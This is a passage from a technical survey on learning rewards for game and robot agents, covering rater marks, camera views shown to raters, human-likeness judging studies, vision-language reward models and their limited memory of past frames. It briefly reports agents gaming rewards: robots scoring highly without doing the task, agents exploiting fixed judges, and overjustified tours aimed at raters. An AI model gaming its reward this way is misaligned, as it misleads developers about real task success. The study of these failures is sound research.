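1. A rater browses the recording, which shows the acting player's view and the dialogue, and marks moments of progress or error. If the instruction is to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck is progress and wandering into the wrong room is an error.
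2. The researchers turn the marks into comparisons. If there is a progress mark between two points in time, the later point counts as better. If there is an error mark, the earlier point does. They discard pairs of times with both kinds of mark between them.
3. A reward model learns a score $U$ for everything that has happened up to a given time. For a later time $t'$ that should beat an earlier time $t$, training minimizes $-\ln \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t})\big)$, where $x_{\le t}$ is the history up to time $t$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. When there are no marks between two times, training pushes their scores together.
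4. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score, $U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$.

A single mark produces many comparisons. If the researchers sample ten moments and the only mark is a progress mark between the fifth and sixth, it separates 25 pairs of moments. In each of those pairs, the later moment should score higher. In each of the other 20 pairs, the two moments should score the same.

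The reward model has an LSTM, so it can in principle use events from early in the episode. In the cave, the rater could see the lava at 0:40 and mark the turn at 2:10 as progress, and the reward model could also retain information about the lava.

Abramson and colleagues collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes per episode, the recordings total roughly 30,000 hours. Most episodes had only one rater. The team first trained agents to imitate people, then trained them by combining imitation with the learned reward.

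When people gave the resulting agents instructions in live five-minute sessions, they judged 89% of the interactions successful. This was about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role, and significantly better than the rate for agents trained by imitation alone. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. For a tower-building task, the researchers repeated the whole process, collecting 55,000 episodes in the first round and 66,000 in the second. After the second round, the agent scored better than people on that task.

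These results show that the approach works at a large scale, but not that it beats clip comparisons, because the researchers didn't train an agent on clip comparisons from the same episodes. The reward model also benefited from imitation training and from artificial mistakes, such as recordings paired with the wrong instruction. Turning marks into comparisons did help in a test that isolated that step. A reward model that predicted the marks directly produced significantly worse agents, though they still did better than agents trained only by imitation.

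Raters who see the whole episode may still not think about all of it. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may mark whatever is easy to judge on the spot, and that their own method gives every mark equal weight. If an agent has to move a chair to reach the duck, raters may mark this step as an error, and the agent may learn to avoid it even when it is the only way to succeed. The researchers propose also collecting judgments of long interactions, but note that this could leave the agent with too little feedback.

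## Camera views and replay tools for judging agents

A longer clip adds only earlier footage from the agent's camera. If the agent in the cave never looked into the left tunnel, a developer has to use something other than the agent's view to show raters what is there.

### What each view adds

| What the rater gets | Missing facts it can restore | Did the agent have them? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own camera | What the agent looked at, such as the lava at 0:40 | Yes, though it may have forgotten them |
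| A chase camera behind the agent | The agent's body and what is beside or behind it | Only if the agent also plays from that camera |
| A top-down map | The layout, the route, and tunnels the agent never looked into | Usually not |
| Several synchronized cameras | Depth, and objects that block each other from one angle | Only if the agent receives every camera's images |
| The on-screen display | The inventory, health, a marker for the goal | Only if its input includes the display |
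| The action log | Which buttons the agent pressed, even if nothing visible happened | Not always |
| A video with pause and rewind | Details the rater missed the first time | Depends on which camera filmed it |
| A replay that the rater can film again from any angle | Anything that the game saved | Often not |

In OpenAI's grasping task, a second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object, which is invisible only from the front. An inventory display would show whether the agent at the door has the key, even if the clip starts long after it picked the key up.

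The right-hand column depends on the game and on how the developer built the agent. *Bleeding Edge* shows players a chase view that they steer with a joystick, and the agent that Jelley and colleagues trained plays from the same picture. In a first-person game, a chase camera could show the rater an enemy behind the agent that the agent can't see, and the agent would look careless for not reacting. The action log gets a "not always" because some agents, including the *Bleeding Edge* one, don't receive their past actions as input. That agent chooses settings for 12 buttons and two joysticks ten times a second, but its only input is the last 32 frames. A rater with the log could look up what the agent had just pressed, while the agent could only infer it from the screen.

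The method in the last row of the table could answer the question about the second trajectory. The camera position in an ordinary video can't be changed afterwards, but a game can save where everything was at each moment and draw the scene again later. A rater could then move the camera into the left tunnel and look for lava. This isn't possible with robots, because the only footage comes from cameras that were in the room.

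### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied how people judge a game character from a single fixed view. They recorded people and two trained agents running to a target in a commercial video game. Sixty employees of the researchers' institution watched pairs of these videos side by side and chose the one they thought more likely to show a human player. They also explained each choice and rated their certainty. Each judge saw ten pairs, of which six showed a person and an agent and four showed the two agents.

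The judges and the agents had very different information. The judges watched the character run through a detailed 3D level. The "symbolic" agent received no picture, only its own position, the direction and distance of the target, and a single number for the average depth of the scene. The "hybrid" agent received the same numbers and a depth image of 32 by 32 pixels. Both agents knew where the target was from the start, so a judge who thought an agent had just spotted it was wrong.

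Devlin and colleagues also cut the last one to three seconds from the videos. Human players stopped their recordings by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end, and judges could have identified them by that pause alone. Other studies that collect ratings from recordings could have similar giveaways.

Judges correctly identified the human player 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. The majority was right for all 12 human-agent pairs, so individual mistakes canceled out. That wouldn't happen in the cave, because every rater there lacks the same fact.

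The other videos in a session may also have influenced the judges. When judges compared the two agents directly, one group chose the hybrid agent as more human-like 78% of the time on average, but the other group did so only 62% of the time. Both groups saw agent videos with matched characteristics, but in their other comparisons, one group compared people with the hybrid agent and the other compared people with the symbolic agent. Devlin and colleagues suggest that anchoring or exposure could explain the difference.

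### An agent that passed, and the cues judges used

Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, a qualitative study of hundreds of crowd-sourced assessments. They concentrated on an agent that judges couldn't reliably tell from a person. A year later, an overlapping team described such an agent in detail in *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023). They started from the hybrid agent, added penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and gave it finer control over its turns. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform each judged six person-agent pairs and could pause, rewind and replay the videos.

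| Agent compared with a person | Judges | Median accuracy | Median uncertainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 1.92 |
| With the added penalties | 92 | 50% | 2.17 |

With six pairs per judge, 83% means five correct answers and 50% means three, which is what guessing would give. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy includes 50%. Passing is easier with fewer judges, because the interval is wider. But the new agent had the most judges, and it also passed in all 100 repeats of the analysis with random samples of 50.

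The judges were as uncertain about the symbolic agent, which they usually detected, as they were about the agent that fooled them. Familiarity with the game didn't predict accuracy either. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and that experience would matter more in the full game.

To find out which cues judges relied on, the researchers sorted 395 of the written explanations into categories. Smoothness of movement came up most, accounting for about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and about 49% of the reasons for calling one less human-like. Judges often mentioned whether the character seemed to have a goal and how it responded to its surroundings, for example by staying on a path or collecting power-ups.

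Judges disagreed about what these cues meant. The more accurate ones tended to describe human movement as smooth, while the less accurate ones more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine. One judge chose the wrong video because the character in the other took a detour, writing, "A human generally would take the easiest route." The instructions had told judges to assume that the human was competent and knew the map. In the cave, that assumption would make the detour look less human, since a competent player who knows the map takes the short tunnel unless something blocks it.

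These studies asked raters who looked human, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often raters misjudge the quality of an agent's play. They do show that people judge largely by movement, which is visible in almost any clip. A visible jerk of the camera will therefore influence raters more than a reason for the agent's behavior that lies outside the clip.

### The same run in six formats

Devlin and colleagues also trained automated judges, which let them vary the input while keeping the runs the same. They trained each judge to distinguish people from agents using 100 recordings of people and 198 of agents, then tested it on the pairs that the human judges had seen. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human majority, averaged over five rounds of training.

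| Input to the automated judge | Person against agent | Agent against agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| The character's position, one moment at a time | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| The character's position, short sequences | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Video, one frame at a time | 63.3% | 22.5% |
| Video, short sequences | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| A "bar code" that squeezes each frame into a single line | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| A top-down picture of the whole route | 58.3% | 52.5% |

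The researchers had expected inputs close to what people see to work best, but coordinates did better than video. They think the video models overfitted to details of the few hundred training recordings. Short sequences helped the video model but made no difference with coordinates. Perhaps the agents ran through places where people rarely go, so a single position can be enough to identify them.

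The top-down picture contains almost the same information as the coordinates, since the researchers drew it from them and lost only the height and timing. Yet the results for the two differ by 27 percentage points, so the format of the input seems to matter as well as the facts in it. However, the test included only 12 person-agent pairs, and the gap between coordinates and short video sequences amounts to one pair.

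None of the automated judges reliably matched people's choices between the two agents, the comparison a developer needs when training an agent to improve. Devlin and colleagues also recommend against using these judges as rewards, because an agent can learn to exploit a judge that never changes.

### Replaying the past before the agent takes over

Videos of complete runs are hard to compare when the runs have different histories. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) introduced DeepMind's *Standardised Test Suite*, which gives every agent the same history. The suite takes its scenarios from recordings of people interacting with each other in a virtual world.

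1. The simulator replays a recording up to a chosen point. The agent receives the observations but doesn't act yet.
2. The agent gets an instruction and takes control.
3. The simulator records how the agent carries on.
4. Raters skip through the video and place one marker, for success or failure. The agent's score is the proportion of its continuations that succeed.

The replay matters most when an instruction depends on something earlier. Suppose a person says, "When I come back, put the duck on the shelf," leaves, and returns a minute later. If the test started when the person returned and the agent's memory was blank, no agent could know what to do, and a low rating would reflect a flaw in the test. With a replay, the agent hears the instruction before the test starts. If its context window holds only three seconds, it will still fail, but because of its own limited memory. The rater also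 has to know what the person said, so the rater needs either a video that includes the instruction or a transcript.

Jelley and colleagues' experiment suggests that an agent can perform worse when it starts with an empty memory. They started their agent at the beginning of the level with an empty context, although in training it had usually seen the preceding animation and earlier play. Before further training on selected examples, it reached a launch pad in only 56% of 1,000 attempts. They name the empty context as one likely reason, and testing the agent with a single character after training it on thirteen as another.

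A replay can't test where an agent would choose to look, because the person in the recording has already made that choice. If that person looked into the left tunnel and saw the lava, the test can show whether the agent uses that memory, but not whether it would have looked. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used in most real kitchens.

The alternative is live evaluation, in which people interact with each agent directly, but this is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that faster measures often correlate poorly with live evaluation. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that scripted tasks, in which a program decides whether the agent succeeded, take a lot of work to create and that their success checks are brittle. It reports that scores on the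 Standardised Test Suite correlate well with people's judgments in live sessions, though individual ratings can still be wrong.

The same paper used the suite to score the playhouse agents that learned from marked moments. These agents did significantly better than agents trained only by imitation, even ones with more than twice as many parameters, and they succeeded faster. Agents trained on the scripted rewards of six tasks scored poorly, which a developer who looked only at those six tasks might have missed.

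### What raters can control

Milani and colleagues let judges pause and rewind the video but didn't test whether this made them more accurate. Replay should help judges catch details that went by too fast, but it can't show them anything the camera missed.

The same limit applies to labelling tools such as RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF, which mainly widen the range of answers a rater can give. RLHF-Blender supports scores, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and written descriptions. In Uni-RLHF, raters can also mark important moments or draw boxes around relevant objects. They can draw a box around a key to show the reward model where to look, for example, but only if the key is in frame.

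Another option is to have the agent show judges what it has done. The MineRL BASALT contests set tasks in the game Minecraft whose success is hard to define in code, and people judged the entries by comparing videos. One task told the agent to build a house that matched the surrounding village, then give a short tour so that the walls and roof would be visible. The tour lets judges see the whole house without a second camera, but it takes time, and if raters reward tours that nobody needs, agents will learn to give them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning behavior that gives up real value to make good work visible to the rater.

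Milani and colleagues also propose letting judges intervene, for example by changing the camera angle or blocking the agent's path. If a rater blocked the long tunnel in the cave, an agent that remembered the lava should wait or look for another way, while one that had never looked might run straight into the short tunnel. The rater would learn more from this than from replays. But the rater has to be present while the agent is running, and Milani and colleagues cite earlier work in which players who had to judge their opponents during a game neglected either the game or the judging.

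### Asking about decisions and outcomes separately

Which view is best depends on what the developer wants to know. To judge whether an agent made a sensible decision, a rater should see what the agent saw. To judge whether the decision worked out, the rater should see as much as possible. These two ratings can point in opposite directions:

| What the agent did | The short tunnel at 2:10 | Decision | Outcome |
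|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the lava at 0:40 and took the long tunnel | Still blocked | Good | Good |
| Saw the lava at 0:40 and took the long tunnel | Open, because the lava drained away | Good | Poor |
| Never looked and took the long tunnel | Blocked | Poor | Good |
| Never looked and took the long tunnel | Open | Poor | Poor |

If raters give a single overall score and weigh both questions equally, a careful but unlucky agent gets the same score as a careless but lucky one. Some raters will probably answer one question and some the other, and the developer won't know which question each rater answered.

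Milani and colleagues wanted to know which character moved as a person would in the real world, but some judges instead considered how a player would handle the controls. Of the 53 written answers the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about players, two were clearly about the real world, and 40 could have been either. The researchers recommend asking both questions so that the contrast makes each one clear.

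The order in which a rater sees the agent's view and the map should matter for embodied agents too. A rater could first watch the agent's view up to the fork and say whether turning right is sensible, then see the map and judge the result. If the rater saw the map first, outcome bias would probably affect their judgment of the decision. Using different raters for the two questions avoids this problem but costs more.

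It is hard to show a rater exactly what the agent saw. The symbolic agent's input is a short list of numbers, which nobody could watch, although an arrow pointing to the target would convey part of it. A rater who watches the *Bleeding Edge* agent's full recording remembers more than the agent does. Cutting the video to the last three seconds would match what the agent has available, but the rater would then approve of decisions that are sensible only for an agent with a very short memory. A developer who wants to find out whether the agent needs a longer memory should show the full recording.

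When raters judge an agent's decisions from the agent's own view, the reward model can receive the same view, which has the practical advantage of giving the agent, rater and reward model the same information. But these raters can't see harm outside that view, such as a vase that a robot knocks over behind it. Raters who judge outcomes can take the vase into account if a camera recorded it, but the reward model then needs that camera's images as well.

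Researchers have tested parts of this advice but not the whole. Wang and colleagues' headset markings made people much better at judging what a robot could see, and the experiments on outcome bias show that results strongly influence how people judge decisions. But neither Devlin and colleagues nor Milani and colleagues compared groups of judges who saw the same runs from different cameras. The Standardised Test Suite's agreement with live sessions doesn't isolate the effect of what raters could see either. A direct test would need four groups of judges, one for each combination of view (the agent's or the map) and question (about decisions or about outcomes). If the advice is right, the map should make ratings of outcomes more accurate and ratings of decisions less fair.

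## How much of an episode vision-language reward models can take in

A vision-language reward model may process only a small part of a recording, even when the recording contains everything that bears on the rating. Software first picks some frames from the video. An image encoder turns each frame into tokens, which here are lists of numbers that describe patches of the picture, and a language model processes these together with the written goal. Some models then write the score as a number in text, and others compute it with a small extra network. A model called TOPReward uses the probability of the answer "true" when asked whether the robot completed the task.

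An early event gets lost if the software never picks a frame that shows it. It can also get lost if the model processes the frame but keeps only a score.

### From a single frame to a whole episode

The simplest design scores one frame against a text goal. VLM-RM does this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and gives higher rewards to images that fit the goal better. No model that reads single frames can detect whether an agent at the door has a key that is out of sight. MineCLIP, a reward model for Minecraft, compares the text with a short window of video instead. The window can show whether the player is walking toward a sheep or away from it, but not whether the player picked up a key a minute ago.

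Robo-Dopamine compares two moments, a "before" and an "after", and returns a signed "hop" $H$ between −1 and 1. As Liang, Lin and colleagues explain in their survey, positive hops scale with the distance that remains and negative hops with the progress already made. If progress so far is $p$, the new value is therefore

$$p' = \begin{cases} p + H(1-p) & \text{if } H \ge 0,\\ p + Hp & \text{if } H < 0.\end{cases}$$

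A hop of +0.5 raises a total of 0.6 to 0.8, and a hop of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.4. The total always stays between 0 and 1. The comparison uses only what is visible at the two moments, so an event between them counts only if it left a visible trace.

Other models take in frames from the whole episode. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model, RoboReward, to give a full attempt one grade from 1 to 5. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting off the end. RoboReward targets short tasks. Its grade can reflect an early mistake but doesn't show which moment lowered it.

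*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every moment of an attempt. For each score, it reads eight frames from the attempt so far, always including the first and the current one. It can also compare two attempts, reading eight frames from each so that it can't treat a video's length as a sign of quality. PRIMO R1, described in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), places the video between separate images of the initial and current states. Its progress estimates were off by an average of 15.5 points out of 100, and by 21.4 on a real humanoid robot that was not in its training data.

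GVL has a general-purpose model estimate progress for frames in shuffled order. Shuffling stops the model from simply writing down rising numbers, but it also removes evidence about the order of events. In the key-and-door game, an agent that goes to the key and then the door can produce the same set of frames as one that goes to the door first. The model can't distinguish the two attempts unless something in the frames reveals the order. GVL also needs the whole recording, so it suits judging finished attempts better than monitoring a robot at work.

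### What falls between the frames

Suppose software picks $n$ evenly spaced frames from an episode of $T$ seconds, including the first and the last. The gap between frames is

$$\Delta = \frac{T}{n-1}.$$

If an event is visible for $d$ seconds at a random time, and $d$ is shorter than the gap $\Delta$ between frames, the chance that a frame shows it is $d/\Delta$. With 32 frames from a ten-minute episode, the gap is $600/31 \approx 19$ seconds, so a one-second event appears in a frame about 5% of the time. The last column of the table assumes 250 tokens per frame, an invented round figure, since the real number depends on the model and the image size.

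| Frames from ten minutes | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a one-second event | Tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 86 seconds | 1% | 2,000 |
| 32 | 19 seconds | 5% | 8,000 |
| 128 | 4.7 seconds | 21% | 32,000 |
| 601 | 1 second | 100% | 150,250 |

If the right score depends on two separate one-second events, 32 frames will include both about 0.3% of the time. But the chance of capturing the evidence depends on how long it stays visible. Picking up a key may take a second, but if the key then hangs from the agent's belt, almost any later frame will show it. A glance at lava leaves nothing for later frames to show. In the cave, eight evenly spaced frames from the first 2:10 would fall at 0:00, 0:19, 0:37, 0:56 and so on, so they would miss a two-second look into the left tunnel at 0:40.

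When a model resamples the episode at every moment, an event can drop out of its input and later return. Suppose a one-second event starts at 1:00, and the model reads eight evenly spaced frames from the start of the episode to the present. At 1:10 the frames are ten seconds apart, and one falls at exactly 1:00. At 1:12 the nearest frames fall at about 0:51 and just before 1:02, so the input no longer includes the event. At 1:24 the frames are 12 seconds apart, and one falls at 1:00 again. The score could therefore rise or fall even though nothing in the world had changed. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that reading a few sampled frames limits Robometer's "ability to memorize specific past key events" in very long or partially observed tasks.

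Sampling an episode more densely, at 601 frames instead of 32, multiplies the tokens by almost 19. Standard attention relates every token to every earlier one, so its computation grows about 350-fold. Using three cameras would triple the tokens again. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the automatic text judges they tested became unreliable above 32,000 tokens. One frame per second would far exceed that length, although results for video may differ.

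Reasoning about each frame and scoring it also takes time, which Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured in *SOLE-R1*. Their own model, also called SOLE-R1, took about one second per frame on a single high-end graphics processor, while GPT-5 took about nine seconds through its public interface. At that rate, GPT-5 would need an hour and a half to score ten minutes of video at one frame per second. In their robot experiments, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score only ten of the 20 frames in each attempt, and both still took more than twice as long as SOLE-R1 did on all 20.

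More history doesn't always improve the score either. The same researchers tried several prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini on ten simple simulated tasks and used the scores to train robots. Showing only the previous and current images from an outside camera worked best, and adding the first image tended to make the results worse. The researchers suspect that the extra images distracted from what had changed. Simple tasks like these depend little on the past, so the experiment measured the harm from extra images where they could help little.

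### Scores that follow the clock

Reward models also need labels, and the easiest to produce come from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets a progress label of $t/T$. These labels need no human annotation, but they are accurate only if the robot makes steady progress.

Suppose every demonstration of the key-and-door task lasts 60 seconds and the robot always picks up the key at 30 seconds, when the progress label is 50%. A model could learn that the robot is halfway when it has the key, or that it is halfway after 30 seconds. Both rules fit the demonstrations, but only the second would assign 50% to a robot that has wandered for 30 seconds without finding the key.

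A popular test can't separate the two rules either. It measures how well a model's scores on successful videos correlate with the order of the frames. A score that simply rose with elapsed time would get a perfect correlation of 1 without using the images. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test also penalizes a model for correctly lowering its score when a robot drops something.

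Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' experiments with Robometer show how little the correlation with frame order reveals. They trained three versions and tested them on robots and scenes from outside the training data. Besides this correlation, they measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. For this they used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

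| Training | Correlation with frame order | Kendall's tau for outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elapsed-time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.31 means the model ranks about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means about 82%. The correlation with frame order hardly changed, even though the model became much better at recognizing which attempts had gone well.

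Developers can create training examples of setbacks by playing part of a demonstration backward and giving it labels that decrease over time. But real accidents don't look like reversed successes. A dropped cup falls and bounces, while a reversed video shows the gripper putting it back. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 with reversed demonstrations but no real failed attempts, robots more often found ways to get high scores without doing the task.

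Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use real setbacks instead. It's hard to say whether a robot that has dropped a cup is 20% or 35% done, but it is clearly less far along than just before the drop. Annotators therefore mark stalls, losses and recoveries, and training enforces only the order. For a moment after a drop with predicted progress $p_t$, the penalty is

$$\big[\max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)\big]^2,$$

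where $p_a$ is the predicted progress before the drop, $p_r$ is the predicted progress after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. If $p_a$ is 0.60, $p_r$ is 0.65 and the margin is 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 for the dropped cup gets a penalty of 0.04, and anything up to 0.5 gets none. Ordinary successful videos still supply elapsed-time labels, which fix the scale.

After 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks, real robots succeeded 60.0% of the time with Event2Reward's scores and 37.8% with Robometer's. The improvement comes from better labels, not a longer memory. At run time, Event2Reward takes as input the instruction, a starting image, a short clip of recent video and sometimes a goal image. It has been trained to recognize drops but keeps no record of them.

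### Carrying the last score forward

SOLE-R1 adds one small link to the past. At each step $t$, its input is

$$x_t = [\,g,\; o_0;\; o_{t-K+1:t},\; p_{t-1}\,].$$

Here $g$ is the written goal, $o_0$ is the first frame, $o_{t-K+1:t}$ are the latest $K$ frames, and $p_{t-1}$ is the model's progress score from one step earlier. The model reasons in writing about what has changed, then gives a new score between −100 and 100, which a simple rule clips and rescales into a reward. Schroeder and colleagues' published prompt shows the first, previous and current timesteps. Their real robots took one action per second, so the pictures covered the start of the attempt and the last second or so. Anything that happened in between could affect the new score only through $p_{t-1}$.

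A single number holds little information. A previous score of 40 could mean that the robot has the key or that it is merely standing close to the door. Even if the model wrote "the gripper now holds the key" one step earlier, the formula carries forward only the score.

A mistake in the score gets passed on too. Suppose, as a simplification, that each new score is a weighted average of the previous score and a fresh estimate from the pictures:

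$$p_t = a\,p_{t-1} + (1-a)\,e_t.$$

If $p_{t-1}$ is 40 points too high and every later estimate $e_t$ is correct, the error after $k$ steps is $40a^k$. With $a = 0.5$, it drops to about 1 point after five steps. With $a = 0.9$, it's still 14 points after ten steps and 5 points after 20. The robot collects undeserved reward the whole time, and an attempt lasted only 20 steps in the experiments on real robots.

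In Robo-Dopamine, by contrast, each chained hop multiplies the existing error by $1-|H|$, by the formula above, so the error shrinks only when the model detects a change. Suppose progress falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the model misses the drop. While the robot stands still, the hops are 0 and the error stays at 0.4. A later hop of +0.5 raises true progress to 0.7 and the estimate to 0.9, which halves the error.

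Schroeder and colleagues sometimes withhold $p_{t-1}$ during training (dropout) so that SOLE-R1 depends less on its last answer and has to learn to estimate progress from the pictures alone. They also vary the number of recent frames. Their ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, cover the written reasoning, the unsuccessful attempts and the general training data, but not this dropout, so it's unclear how much it helps.

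Dropout is also a drawback when the current images are ambiguous. If the key is hidden in a backpack, the previous score may be the only evidence that the agent picked it up. A model that has learned to discount the previous score will discount this evidence too, because the score alone doesn't show whether it reflects a real event or an earlier mistake.

Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. For SOLE-R1, 34% came from missing a brief contact or change, such as a latch releasing, which can happen between two scored frames. Another 29% came from objects whose state was ambiguous in the camera views. GPT-5's most common error, at 42%, was perceiving success that hadn't happened. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores when it is unsure, which makes it harder to exploit but can leave a robot without credit for a completed step.

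### Recurrent progress models

A recurrent model can carry forward more than a single score. The one that Wang, Niu and colleagues present, called REMORA, keeps eight memory slots for each camera, each holding a list of numbers. The size of this memory doesn't change however long the episode lasts. For every new frame, REMORA

1. compares the memory with the current picture to produce a candidate for the new memory,
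2. mixes the old memory and the candidate, and
3. adds information from the updated memory to its description of the current picture before estimating progress.

The mixing rule is

$$M_t = \mathrm{LN}\big((1-G_t)\odot M_{t-1} + G_t\odot C_t\big),$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $C_t$ is the candidate, and the gate $G_t$ sets how much of each number to replace. The symbol $\odot$ means that this happens separately for each number, and LN rescales the result. Leaving the rescaling aside, suppose the memory updates once per second and holds the lava at 0:40. If the gate is always 0.01, about 40% of that information remains at 2:10. If the gate is 0.05, only 1% does.

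Training doesn't directly train the gate to retain information for a minute. The researchers stop the learning signal between frames, so an error at one frame adjusts how the model handles that frame but not how it stored earlier ones. If REMORA scores an agent incorrectly at the door, that error doesn't correct its earlier failure to store the key.

The researchers tested REMORA on ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot recordings they built for this purpose. In one task the robot moves and flips parcels, and in the other it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and stores them. Annotators marked each stage and each mistake. The progress labels rise within stages and fall during mistakes. The table gives the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

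| Model | Parcels | Bottles |
|---|---:|---:|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| Four frames from the last 0.1 seconds | 1.49 | Not tested |
| Four frames from the last second | 1.20 | Not tested |
| Four frames from the last 3 seconds | 1.14 | Not tested |
| REMORA without its peak rule | 1.09 | 6.04 |
| SARM, a stage-tracking model | 1.77 | 3.47 |

Longer windows helped, and the recurrent memory did slightly better than the longest one. But the difference is only 0.04 points, and the parcel recordings last about 14 seconds on average, so a three-second window covers a good part of each. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contained a mistake. The bottle recordings last about 25 seconds, and 25 of the 120 in the test contained mistakes, but the researchers didn't try the fixed windows on them. The results therefore give little evidence about remembering something for minutes.

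The peak rule mattered more. REMORA estimates a probability for each of 201 levels of progress, and an ambiguous picture can produce two peaks. For example, a gripper above a basket might mean 20% progress if the robot is on its way to fetch a bottle and 70% if it has just put one down. If the two peaks are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the picture can make the median jump from one to the other. The peak rule instead picks the peak closest to REMORA's previous estimate. This cut the error by 45% on the bottle task but did not help with the parcels.

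This rule can also prolong a mistake. If the last estimate was wrongly at 65% and the peaks are at 20% and 70%, REMORA picks 70% and stays there until a new picture removes that peak. The bottle results suggest that continuity helps more often than it hurts, at least when recordings resemble the training data. But every recording in ReSTEP eventually ends in success, so the dataset can't be used to test what happens when a robot never recovers.

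The progress labels are also partly a convention. During a mistake, the label falls no faster than it was rising before. The average marked mistake on the bottle task lasts just under two seconds, which at a typical pace lowers the label by about 9 points. Two mistakes of equal length can lower it by the same amount, even if one undoes the whole task and the other barely matters.

### Stages, written notes and event records

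SARM, the last model in the table, estimates which stage of a known procedure the robot has reached and how much of that stage is complete. Stage labels don't assume that every demonstration runs at the same speed, so a robot that takes twice as long to flip a parcel isn't scored as further along for taking longer. The score includes only the stage and the fraction completed, so it leaves out details such as which tunnel was blocked unless someone made them part of a stage.

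The main danger is choosing the wrong stage. Suppose a procedure has four stages worth 25 points each, and an arm moving through empty space could be halfway through the first or the last. The score is either 12.5 or 87.5, and a precise estimate of progress within the stage doesn't help. On ReSTEP, SARM's average error was higher than REMORA's in both tasks, but SARM ordered moments of the bottle task slightly better, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 versus 0.959.

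Text can hold facts that don't fit into a stage number. A model could read the video in pieces and pass a note from one piece to the next, such as "lava in the left tunnel at 0:40, key not yet found". The note takes a few dozen tokens instead of the thousands needed for the frames, and a developer can read it. But it omits the pictures and anything that didn't seem important when the model wrote it. If the first note leaves out the lava, no later step can recover that information without going back to the video.

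Liang, Lin and colleagues describe two such models. R²VLM estimates progress in long tasks through recurrent steps of reasoning. ProcVLM lists the remaining actions and derives a score from the list, so progress rises as the list gets shorter. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that if the list is wrong, ProcVLM will produce a smooth score for the wrong procedure. SOLE-R1 provides the best measured evidence for written reasoning, even though it discards its text after each step. Without the reasoning, its scores became flatter and noisier, and often didn't reflect small but decisive changes such as a gripper closing.

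An event record is stricter than a free-form note. A method called ARS uses vision-language models to check which events took place during an attempt, then builds a progress score from the events they verify. Such a record could provide the input to the reward machine for the key and the door, which, like any reward machine, would ignore events that aren't on the developer's list.

A permanent record also accumulates false alarms. Suppose a checker looks once per second for a key pickup and wrongly reports one 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report within a minute is

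$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%.$$

From then on, the machine would reward the agent for opening the door without the key. Requiring two reports in a row would make false alarms much rarer, but it would also miss more of the brief events that the record is supposed to preserve.

Nie and colleagues' annotation process suggests how reliable careful event labels can be. GPT-5.6 Sol first searched each recording for possible events, then examined those stretches more densely and used later footage where it helped. Its main label matched an independent human annotator's in about 88% of 8,146 recordings, and a third party reviewed the disagreements. Searching coarsely before looking closely saves many tokens, but it misses an event if the first pass finds no sign of it. If the record includes the time of each event, a later check can return to the frames around that time and correct the entry, which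 isn't possible if only a score was kept.

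## Tests of reward models on hidden views and undone progress

Besides remembering the past, a reward model has to handle missing camera views and take back reward when a robot undoes its own work. Liang, Lin and colleagues published a benchmark for both problems, RRM-Bench-1K, with their survey. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, such as wiping a table or putting books back on a shelf. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, some mounted on the robots' wrists. The robots were running learned policies, so their failures were not staged.

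The benchmark's annotators labeled what happened separately from what each camera shows. To label what happened, they split each instruction into parts and marked when the robot completed, failed at or undid a part. A program then turned these marks into a score over time. They also recorded whether each view gives sufficient (715 videos), partial (374) or insufficient (28) evidence to judge the task. If a robot puts a cup on a saucer while its wrist camera points elsewhere, the cup counts as placed because another camera shows it, but the wrist view gets a lower evidence label. The separate labels allow the researchers to change the camera while keeping the events the same.

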